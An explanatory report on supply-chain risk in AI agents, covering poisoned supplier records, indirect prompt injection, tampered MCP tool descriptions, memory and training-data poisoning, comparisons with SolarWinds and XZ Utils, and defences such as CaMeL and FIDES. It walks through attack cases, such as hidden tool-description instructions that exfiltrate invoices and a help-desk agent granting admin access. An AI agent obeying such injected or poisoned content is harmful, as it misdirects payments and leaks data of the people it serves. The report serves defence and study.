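# Supply-Chain Risk in AI Agents: How Compromised Trusted Data Leads to Harmful Actions

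## How a poisoned source becomes an action

Supply-chain risk in AI agents is the risk that an agent does harm because a source it relies on has been compromised. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads information, chooses a step and calls a tool, which may send money, run code or change a record. It relies on sources that other people or systems supply, such as documents, databases, stored memory, tool descriptions, software packages and training data. An attacker who alters, or "poisons", one of these sources can get the agent to do harm with permissions its owner granted for legitimate work, without breaking into the agent itself.

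The term "supply-chain risk" comes from software supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker compromises a component, build system or distribution channel to reach the people who use the software. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a case in which an intruder enters a vendor's network and adds malicious code before the vendor ships the product, as in the attack on SolarWinds. With AI agents, the compromised component can also be data. For example, an agent that reads a wrong account number from a database can send a payment to the wrong account.

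### The agent loop and the tool call

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. Like the request, this section concerns systems whose actions leave persistent changes outside the system itself.

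The model makes none of those changes directly. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, for example a payment tool with an account number, an amount and a reference. Software outside the model executes the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the loop in five steps:

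1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs each tool and collects the output.
4. The program sends the model the whole conversation so far, with the output added.
5. The steps repeat from the second until the model replies without asking for a tool.

The action layer is where a tool call takes effect outside the model. Ordinary code runs there, so a developer can write rules that block a call regardless of the model's output.

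The model receives all its information about the current task as text, called the context. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) divides the context into instructions from the developer and the user, and agent data returned by tools. Conventional software keeps code and data strictly apart, but an agent's context has no enforced boundary between instructions and data, so the model has to infer which is which from wording and punctuation.

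### An invoice, stage by stage

Suppose a company has an agent that pays approved invoices. To guard against forged invoices, the agent ignores any bank details printed on the invoice and looks up the supplier's account in an internal record. It then calls a payment tool. An attacker who has stolen a purchasing clerk's password opens one supplier's record and changes only the account number. The rest of the attack has seven stages.

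1. Source compromised. The supplier record now holds the attacker's account number.
2. Content retrieved. An invoice from that supplier arrives, perhaps weeks later, and the agent looks up the record. Until then the change has no effect.
3. Content believed or obeyed. The model takes the number to be the supplier's account. ("Believed" is shorthand for output that uses the content as fact, and "obeyed" for output that follows it as an instruction.)
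4. Tool call issued. The model requests a payment for the right invoice and the right amount, to the wrong account.
5. Call permitted. Software at the action layer confirms that the agent may make payments and that the sum is below its limit, and lets the call through.
6. Effect in the world. The bank moves the money.
7. Possible spread. The agent notes in the ledger that it paid the supplier at this account. Next month's run, or another agent that reconciles payments, reads the note as confirmation.

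In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) divide the sequence differently, into six stages: insertion, exposure and selection, interpretation and planning, activation and action, persistence and propagation, and finally detection, containment and recovery. The list above splits their "activation and action" stage into a call issued, a call permitted and an effect. This split is useful because different machinery handles each step, and a control that does nothing about the model's request may still stop the payment. They also stress that insertion and activation can happen far apart in time and in different components, which makes it hard to connect a loss in June with an edit in April.

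Permission checks offer limited protection here because the agent is doing what it has permission to do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a similar scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look normal because they record a trusted agent's identity. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a party without authority gets a party with authority to act for it.

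The harm can also continue after the first bad action. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical help-desk agent asked to find out why a user called Bob cannot log in. The agent accepts an entry from a spoofed sender as authoritative. It changes its plan from investigating the failure to giving Bob administrator access, runs the command to do so, and stores "Bob has admin" in its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent reads that memory and trusts Bob's requests more. By then, deleting the original entry would change nothing, because the false fact is also in the agent's memory.

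An attack has to pass the stages in order, so the chance of harm is a product. If $p_1$ is the chance that the attacker compromises the source, and each later $p_i$ is the chance of passing stage $i$ given that the attack has passed all the earlier ones, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5 \, p_6 .$$

Laboratory studies rarely measure the whole product of probabilities. The researchers usually plant the poison themselves, which sets $p_1$ to 1, and many also make sure that the agent retrieves it. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the goal defined by the study. A rate of 80% therefore does not mean an 80% chance of a loss.

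*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measures some of the factors separately. The researchers ran OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, with live connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They planted content in the agent's files in one session and tried to trigger the harmful action in another. With the model Claude Opus 4.6, the agent accepted false memories in 87.5% of attempts. When the researchers forced the false memory into place, the harmful action followed 60.0% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 53%, while the end-to-end runs gave 44.2%; the figures come from separate experiments, so they should agree only roughly. The study does not cover the earlier step of how an attacker gets into a position to feed the agent false memories.

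### Four kinds of poison

The best-known way to poison a source is to insert malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. NIST calls this agent hijacking, though the more common name is indirect prompt injection. In the invoice example, the attacker would leave the account number unchanged and write in the record's notes field that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay a new account. The attack works only if the model follows an instruction it finds in its data. Defenders can look for such instructions, because a notes field should not contain commands.

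False data can cause a harmful action without an injected instruction. In the running example, the account field holds an account number, as it should, and the only instruction is the user's, to pay the approved invoices. The agent pays whichever account the record lists. In its context, a poisoned record differs from a correct one only in some digits, which don't show who owns the account. A model that perfectly resisted injected instructions would make the same payment, and so would a careful human clerk who followed the company's rule.

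Choi and colleagues have measured something close to this. Their attacker can write only in places open to outsiders, such as the body of an email, but shapes the text so that the model mistakes part of it for data that the email service itself produced, such as the sender's address. Write $I$ for the instructions, $D_T$ for the trusted data, $D_U$ for the untrusted data and $D_A$ for what the attacker adds (the sign $\|$ means "with this embedded in it"). The attack succeeds when

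$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\; D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A,\; D_U)),$$

that is, when the model's output is nearly what it would have been had the attacker's text stood among the trusted data. The agent still performs the user's task, on the attacker's values. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of trials and disguised data in up to 50.0%. The attacker in the invoice example has an easier job still. The false account number is already part of $D_T$, so the situation on the right-hand side of the formula is where that attacker starts. There is no disguise for a defence to see through, and the model misreads nothing.

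Altered capabilities are changes to an agent's tools, code, or skills. Skills are reusable folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. If an attacker rewrites the payment tool to send money elsewhere, the theft happens after the model has made a correct request from a correct supplier record. OpenClaw's skills allow this kind of attack because their scripts run directly on the owner's machine without passing through the model. When Wang, Tu and colleagues gave the agent a safety checklist to work through before acting, attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because the scripts ran without going through the checklist.

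Changing a tool's written description can also be enough to cause a harmful action. Microsoft's security researchers describe an attack pattern against an agent that helps analysts with supplier invoices. The agent validates bank details through an outside service that the company has approved. It connects to the service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call external tools. A developer at the service then pushes an update that leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged but adds hidden instructions to the description that the model reads. These instructions direct the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the next validation request, supposedly as a fraud check. In some configurations, the new description goes live without another review. When an analyst asks a routine question about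 a supplier, the agent gives an answer that shows no sign of a problem and sends the summary to the attacker. Each step is within the agent's normal permissions. Because the instructions arrive in a tool description, a filter that inspects only retrieved documents would miss them.

The last kind of poison is altered training data, which lets an attacker corrupt the model before anyone deploys it. Suppose the company had trained its agent on past payments, and the attacker had slipped in examples that tie a certain phrase on an invoice to a certain account. When a later invoice contained that phrase, the agent might pay that account even if the supplier record was correct and the payment tool was sound. An investigator would find no false entry in anything the agent read that day, because the poison would be in the model's parameters. NIST puts poisoned training data in the same category as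 attacks on a running model, and lists models with deliberately placed backdoors separately.

### Untrusted sources and compromised trusted ones

Anyone can write a web page, a product review or an email. A prudent designer assumes that some of these writers are hostile, and builds the agent so that such text has little influence over payments. But the company accepts the contents of its supplier record without a separate check, and keeps the record largely so that nobody has to make one. Once an attacker has changed the record, an agent that follows the advice to rely only on trusted sources will pay the wrong account. Researchers designed most of the experiments to test untrusted text, whereas this report is about compromised trusted sources.

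*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) states the field's usual assumption that the developer's and the user's prompts are trustworthy and that data fetched by tools from outside is not. Later work often separates trusted from untrusted content more finely and assumes that the attacker cannot alter the trusted part. On a shopping site, for example, *Secure-CUA* (2026) trusts the site's own buttons and labels but not customer reviews. *S1-Evo* (2026) lets the attacker add text to one untrusted field, such as a support ticket, but not change the rules or the trusted fields. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) allows for poisoned content in what the agent retrieves, but assumes that the tools' code is sound and leaves tampering on the way to the agent out of scope. Choi and colleagues assume benign tools and benign third-party services. Even *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which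 describes the whole problem as a supply chain with one branch for data and one for tools, assumes an attacker who pollutes public sources and tool registries without breaching anyone's infrastructure. These assumptions are reasonable, since a study has to hold something fixed and the open web is where most attackers can write.

The experiment closest to the invoice example is in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and it has the same limit. Its attacker works through emails, reviews and transaction notes, and cannot alter protected authoritative records. The paper uses 144 paired tasks in banking, travel, workplace and messaging settings, each with a clean version and an attacked one. The attacker tries to change one or more arguments of a tool call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of a transfer. With no defence, the attacker's value ended up in the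 executed call in 93.06% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% with GPT-4o. The paper proposes a defence that traces each argument back to its source and checks whether that source has the authority to set it. This cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3.6-27B to 9.03%. In the invoice example, the supplier record has that authority, so the same check would presumably approve the stolen account number.

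Such results probably underestimate how often models would believe or obey content planted in a compromised trusted source, because a model that acts on a stranger's email has even less reason to doubt its own company's records. Planting the content, the first stage, is harder, since anyone can post a review but changing a supplier record takes a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a flaw in the database. Defences carry over worst, because many of them work by keeping untrusted text away from decisions, which does not stop bad data from a trusted source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) is an exception that addresses this problem directly. Its monitor gives every stored item an integrity label based on the channel it came through, so false items from a compromised trusted channel are labelled as trusted. The design therefore requires two independent trusted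 parties before it raises an item's standing. For the invoice agent, that could mean the record plus a confirmation from the supplier by another route.

The two cases can also overlap, because untrusted content becomes trusted when someone copies it into a trusted record. A clerk who updates a supplier record based on a forged email turns a stranger's claim into company data. Agents do the same when they save what they read. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the attacker writes to an agent's memory through ordinary untrusted channels, such as a web page the agent visits. The attacker wants the agent to act on the false information in a later session, with nothing visibly wrong when it is saved. Experiments on memory are therefore partial evidence about compromised trusted sources, even when the attacker starts as an outsider.

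The evidence comes in four kinds. Conceptual and formal analysis can prove that a design blocks a class of attack provided its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in a particular company's system. Laboratory experiments measure how often a poison already in place leads to a harmful tool call, for given models and tasks. They don't measure how often attackers get it into place, and their results become outdated as new models come out. Scans of registries, the public catalogues from which people install packages, skills and tools, count the dangerous items on offer, and field experiments test whether real agents and their users adopt them, but a malicious item may be listed without ever hurting anyone. Incident reports can establish that a whole chain, from source to loss, has happened at least once, but they don't show much about how often, because victims and vendors choose what to disclose.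 Evidence about defences is thin in all four kinds. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources and found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard against it, of which only 278 had been directly tested.

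## The comparison with software supply-chain attacks

The term "supply-chain risk" suits a poisoned supplier record in one respect, because harm reaches an agent much as malicious code reaches the users of a software package. The comparison is weaker for defences. Checks on origin, which were built for packages, also work for tool descriptions and prompts, but they cannot show that the bank account number in a supplier record is correct.

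### SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Thompson's compiler

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. By September 2019 intruders had entered the company's network; the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put a small program on the build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product. When a build of Orion began, this program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and it restored the original afterwards. The intruders left the stored source code alone because a developer might have noticed a change there. SolarWinds signed the result with its certificate and sent it out as a routine update between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor lay idle for up to two weeks on each machine before it contacted the intruders, who then broke into about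 a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

The XZ Utils attacker became a maintainer of the project instead of breaking into it. XZ Utils is a free compression library that most versions of Linux include, and for years one volunteer maintained it. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful patches, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February and March 2024 released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. The payload was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that unpacked it during a build was only in the release archives that Linux distributors download, so people who read the repository could not see the script.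 On some systems the library loads into the same process as the remote-login server, where the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated releases of Linux.

Forty years earlier, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading source code cannot rule out such a trap. His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run.

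1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. Add a second alteration: whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the result.
3. Compile this version once, install it, and delete both alterations from the source.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler puts the trap into every new compiler it builds. Thompson concluded that people who use software have to trust those who wrote it. David A. Wheeler later described a partial remedy called diverse double-compiling. An investigator compiles the compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Because the second compiler is independent, a match clears the suspect unless both compilers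 contain the same trap.

### How far the structure carries over

In each of these cases, an attacker makes one change upstream. Downstream users receive it through a channel they already trust, and it takes effect with permissions they have already granted. Orion had broad access to the networks it monitored, and the remote-login server has full control of its machine. The invoice agent fits this pattern, with the supplier record as the trusted channel.

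A software supply-chain attack can harm many victims through one compromise, but only some attacks on AI agents work this way. A malicious tool, skill or model can reach every organisation that installs it. A falsified supplier record has one victim, the company that owns it, although a false bank account number in that record can misdirect every later payment to the supplier.

In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, another version of the *SoK* paper mentioned earlier, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe where they think the comparison fails. Developers settle ordinary software's dependencies when they build or deploy it, so they can list them, trace each to a vendor and check it before anything runs. These dependencies form a graph without loops, because an application depends on a library but the library does not depend on the application. An agent acquires its dependencies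 while it runs, and the list is open-ended because the model's reasoning determines what the agent reads or calls next. The agent's output can also return later as input, which creates a loop. The paper also contrasts attacks on flaws in code with attacks that manipulate the meaning of text. It is a taxonomy with no experiments of its own, and the success rates it gives come from other studies. Its contrasts are useful, but they make ordinary software seem more orderly than it is.

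Ordinary software also takes in new code after it is released. Web pages load scripts from other companies' servers on every visit, and many programs update themselves. A larger difference than timing is that in an agent, a model chooses what to take in. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that invents a plausible name for a package that does not exist. An attacker who has guessed the name and registered it can then get the agent to install malicious code. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is a developer mistyping a package's name.

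Only some agents have dependencies that can be listed. The invoice agent reads one database and calls one payment tool, so its owner can list both. But the list doesn't include the individual values in the database, and the attacker changes one of those. An agent that browses the web has no such list.

Thompson's attack already depended on a loop, because each compiler is built with an earlier one. Such loops are now more common. Many agents routinely save notes and read them back, which gives harmful content a way to spread.

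The contrast between code flaws and manipulated meaning seems the weakest. The backdoor that reached SolarWinds' customers was not a programming error, since it worked exactly as the intruders had designed it. A wrong account number is not manipulative language either. The practical difference is that an analyst can take a suspicious program apart and show that it contacts a stranger's server, but would find nothing odd in the wrong account number itself. The number also would not slow logins, as malicious code can.

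### What the software controls verify

Pinning fixes a dependency to one reviewed version. The developer records the version's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. The installer later computes the hash of the file it receives and rejects the file if the two hashes differ. A match shows that the file is the one the developer chose, but not that it is safe. Pinning XZ Utils to a version that predated the backdoor would have protected a company in March 2024, but a company that had reviewed version 5.6.1, missed the backdoor and pinned that version would have kept the backdoor. Pins also protect only while they stay unchanged, and *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) notes that coding agents routinely regenerate the files that hold them.

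A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a file's exact bytes. Keys are easy to lose or steal, so the free service Sigstore replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates. Once a signer proves an identity, such as an email address or an automated build job, Sigstore issues a certificate for it and records the signature in a public log. Malicious code can still carry a genuine signature, as SolarWinds' backdoored update and Jia Tan's releases of XZ Utils did.

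A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components and their versions but does not check them. It becomes useful after someone discovers a problem. Once Freund had published his findings, an organisation with complete SBOMs could quickly find every system that contained the two bad versions.

Build attestation is a signed record of how someone made a piece of software. With the in-toto framework, a project's owner signs a plan that names each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier can then confirm that the right parties performed every step and that no files changed between steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build records by how hard they are to falsify. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs a record that ties the package to its source repository. Level 3 also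 isolates builds so that one cannot affect another or reach the signing key. Such a record could have exposed the extra script in XZ Utils, because the release archive did not match the repository. But Jia Tan was also authorized to change the repository and had already hidden the payload there.

An attack in May 2026 tested these controls together. SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework, describes how an attacker published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attacker proposed a code change from an outside copy of the repository, and a misconfigured workflow ran the attacker's code with the repository's access. That code planted files in a cache that the release workflow later reused. During the next release, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the malicious files. Sigstore issued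 a certificate because the token was genuine, and the attestations named the correct builder, repository and workflow. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reported that the security firm StepSecurity described the malicious packages as having valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA disputes the level, saying that the build platform lacked the isolation Level 3 requires, which would have blocked the poisoned cache. Both agree that the attestations were accurate but could not show that an attacker's code had run inside the build. The useful clue was that packages had appeared even though both release runs had failed. An independent party building from the same source on its own machines would also have got a different result, much as in Wheeler's test.

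### The same controls on documents, memories and database fields

Engineers could apply all four controls to the things an agent reads. The table gives the most that each could establish.

| Control | Document | Memory entry | Database field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | The text is the same as at its last review | The entry is the same as when the agent saved it | The value is the same as at its last review, so every proper update needs a new one |
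| Signing | Which person or system issued it | Which agent or user wrote it | Which account entered it |
| Bill of materials | Which documents the agent can retrieve | Which entries the agent read in a given run | Which records the agent read in a given run |
| Attestation | Who wrote, edited and approved it | Which session and which source it came from | Who changed it, when, and with whose approval |

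Nothing in the table addresses whether the data is true. In the invoice example, the thief used a purchasing clerk's password, so a signing system would have certified the new account number as the clerk's. An attestation would have correctly recorded the clerk's name, the time and the old value. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes the log in such a case as "an accurate account of a compromised thing behaving legitimately". The TanStack attack worked the same way, but through a build server instead of a database.

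A piece of logic from 1993 shows what is missing. In *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin write "$A \text{ says } s$" when a party $A$ makes a statement $s$, and they define control as

$$A \text{ controls } s \;\equiv\; (A \text{ says } s) \supset s ,$$

where $\supset$ means "implies". A valid signature establishes that $A$ says $s$. To conclude that $s$ is true, the reader also has to assume that $A$ controls $s$, and no cryptography can supply that assumption.

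The assumption is safe almost by definition when the source decides the thing it is stating. The maintainers of XZ Utils decide which file is release 5.6.1, and a finance director decides the company's payment limit. But nobody at the company decides a supplier's bank account number. The clerk only reports it, and may be mistaken, dishonest or an impostor. Similarly, Jia Tan could decide what went into the XZ Utils release but could not make it harmless by signing it.

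Signing and pinning therefore suit instructions and settings better than facts. A tool description, for example, is a fixed text from a known publisher and should rarely change. A hash check would have caught the silent update in Microsoft's example of the invoice assistant, where the new description contained an instruction to send out unpaid invoices. Ordinary scanners would probably miss it. *Five Primitives* points out that an edited description changes an agent's behaviour without changing the code or version number, and that conventional supply-chain tools do not check descriptions. System prompts have the same weakness. The developer Velida, in *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, describes a health-data agent that loads its prompt from a cloud configuration store. Someone who edited the store directly would change the agent's behaviour at its next restart, with no trace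 in the code's history.

The check is limited even for tools. When a tool runs on its publisher's server, the hash covers the tool's description but not its code or the answers it returns.

Software inventories carry over surprisingly well to AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) counts retrieval indexes and prompt templates as part of an agent's supply chain, and *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain* proposes a "Context Bill of Materials" to track what an agent depends on at run time. If the invoice company kept such a list for each run, it could find every payment that had used the false record, but it would need another way to discover that the record was false.

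Confirmation from the supplier is the closest thing to an independent rebuild for the account number itself. Software is easier to check when its build is reproducible, because two honest builds give identical files that a machine can compare. A fact about the world has no source code to rebuild it from, so somebody has to find a suitable second source for each kind of fact.

### The confused-deputy view

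Many security specialists think the supply-chain comparison misses the root problem. They see the agent as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on an outsider's behalf. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected system directory. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the company's billing records. Every component was genuine, but the compiler had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's.

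David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text separately so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model can't enforce this separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prefer its owner's instructions, or marking external text as data, makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

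An attacker who can inject instructions doesn't need to compromise a supplier, which is a strong argument against relying on provenance. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. A recruiter's agent has to read CVs from strangers, so its owner cannot restrict it to approved authors. A correctly signed email tool will also deliver a malicious email. Jiang and colleagues, who favour cryptographic provenance, accept much of this. They say safe use of a tool requires that it is the intended tool, its code is untampered, its use matches what the user wants, and its authority is limited. Approved lists and bills of materials help with the tool's identity and code, but a manipulated agent can still use a verified tool to do harm.

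People who start from the confused deputy problem first limit what the system can do. David C recommends enforcing these limits with ordinary code, whatever the model produces, and endorses a rule from an exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. The rule is that when a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore have no tool that a stranger should not use. David C also advises logging tool calls and investigating failed ones, since attackers usually need several tries, and warns against filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can always reword them. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

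Advice that starts from the supply chain has a different emphasis. Microsoft tells companies to keep an inventory of approved publishers, name an owner for every third-party server, and review a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt. The two lists overlap, since Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but a company with limited time would begin in different places depending on which list it followed.

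Neither view handles the invoice example completely. The account number came from a purchasing clerk, who may edit supplier records but may not make payments. Willison's rule, applied strictly, would stop the agent from paying anyone, because every account number comes from someone in purchasing. A looser reading that counts the record as the company's own would let the agent pay the thief. Information-flow designs try to make such rules more precise by tracking who influenced each value, but the problem in this example is a wrong account number, not confusion about whose orders to follow.

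The confused-deputy view better explains injected instructions, while the supply-chain view better explains false facts and altered tools. Some controls are worth having on either view. For example, ordinary code at the action layer could hold the first payment to any recently changed account until someone confirms the change with the supplier. This would stop the theft whether the attacker had planted an instruction or a false account number, provided the attacker could not also supply the confirmation.

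### How OWASP and MITRE classify the risk

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts contributed to it. One category, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, explains in the slide deck *Agentic Security* that ASI04 covers third-party tools, prompts, models and other agents that an agent loads as it runs. Poisoned memory and retrieval stores have their own category, ASI06. Injected instructions that change an agent's goal belong to ASI01, and the confused deputy comes under ASI03, on identity and privilege.

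The example closest to the invoice theft is in another category, ASI09, which covers people trusting an agent too much. In it, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and a finance employee approves the payment. The case would belong in ASI06 if it were classified by cause, but OWASP classifies it by how the harm finally happens. A company that assigned each category to a different team could easily end up with no team responsible for such a case.

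The supply-chain category also covers more than its name suggests. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates it with an exploit of GitHub's MCP tool, in which researchers placed instructions in a public issue and an agent read and followed them. This was an indirect prompt injection from a source open to anyone. Nobody had tampered with the tool, so signing it would not have prevented the attack. Yet, as SC Media observed, the framework repeatedly recommends software supply-chain controls: signed manifests, bills of materials and strict lists of approved components.

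MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, draws the boundary more narrowly in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The *AI Agent Tool* entry classes a compromised tool as a form of AI supply-chain compromise, because one bad tool can give an attacker access through all the agent's other tools. ATLAS lists poisoned data under separate techniques. *RAG Poisoning* covers documents planted where a system will search for them, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers memory and conversation history, and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content planted where a tool will fetch it. The entries on search and tool data include false information as well as injected instructions, so ATLAS covers the kind of poison in the invoice example but doesn't call it a supply-chain attack.

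Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* summarises an ATLAS case study close to that example. An employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a vendor's bank details. An outsider with no account at the company has planted content that makes Copilot give the outsider's bank details instead and cite a reputable file as the source. The employee transfers the money. One of the techniques Zenity added to ATLAS is attaching a correct citation to the wrong data. A signature on the cited file could still be valid in such a case, because the attacker never had to change the file.

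## Tracking where data came from: formal models and what they guarantee

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, recording how much the owner trusts its source, and checks the labels before the data can affect anything important. For agents, it offers unusually strong guarantees against injected instructions, because ordinary code checks the labels without relying on the model's judgement. These guarantees don't cover a false account number in a supplier record that the company has labelled as trusted.

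### Labels, lattices and noninterference

Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of labelling data in 1976, mainly to protect secrets. Denning's model arranges labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination, so a report drawn from one public file and one secret file counts as secret. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of MITRE, reversed the idea to protect data from corruption, by keeping doubtful data out of anything people rely on. Under one of Biba's policies, a program that reads a low-integrity file drops to that file's level. A labelled agent that reads a stranger's email drops to a lower level in much the same way.

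The simplest agent designs use two labels, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$). A result takes the lowest integrity label among its inputs:

$$\ell(\text{result}) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell(x_n),$$

where $\sqcup$ gives $U$ if any of the labels is $U$. A sensitive tool call then runs only if the decision to make it and the arguments it carries meet a required label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the strict version as

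$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n = T,$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool and the other labels belong to its arguments.

The property such rules aim at is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Write $t$ for a system's trusted inputs, $u$ for its untrusted ones, and $F(t,u)$ for the outputs it treats as trusted. The system has noninterference if

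$$F(t,u) = F(t,u') \quad \text{for all } t, u, u'.$$

An attacker who controls only the untrusted input $u$ cannot change a trusted output, whatever text they write. This guarantee depends on someone first sorting the inputs correctly into trusted ($t$) and untrusted ($u$).

### CaMeL: the plan comes first

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a proposal by Simon Willison to split an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. It would handle the invoice run like this:

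1. A privileged model receives the user's request to pay this week's approved invoices. It sees no invoice and no supplier record. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the invoices, looks up each supplier and sends the money.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs something from free text, such as a due date in a letter, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer comes back as a structured value.
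4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and carries the tags over to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function looks at the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the letter reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return the wrong due date, but it cannot add a step to the program. The tags deal with what is left, since a wrong value can still do harm inside the right call. Nikolaou and colleagues give a typical rule for payments:

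$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point of every possible run". Whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source.

The CaMeL paper left formal proof to later work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models a planner of this type in a small programming language and applies a noninterference theorem to it, which states that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. In its worked example, the quarantined model extracts an email address from a stranger's message, and the address keeps the untrusted label wherever the program passes it.

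CaMeL's protection assumes that the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools are trustworthy, and that the policies and interpreter are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps: the trust placed in the initial prompt, manipulated output, and side channels such as the time a step takes. Someone must also write the policies for each setting. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison partly because such policies did not fit the common test set-up.

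A program written before anyone has read the data works well for routine tasks such as paying invoices, but much less well for a request like "complete the tasks due today in my to-do list", because nobody can plan the steps without reading the list.

### FIDES: the plan grows as the agent reads

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time and controls what the model sees as it does so.

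1. The conversation starts out trusted, because it holds only the user's request and the developer's instructions.
2. A tool returns data with labels on its fields. FIDES shows the model the trusted fields and replaces each untrusted one with the name of a variable.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing what is in it.
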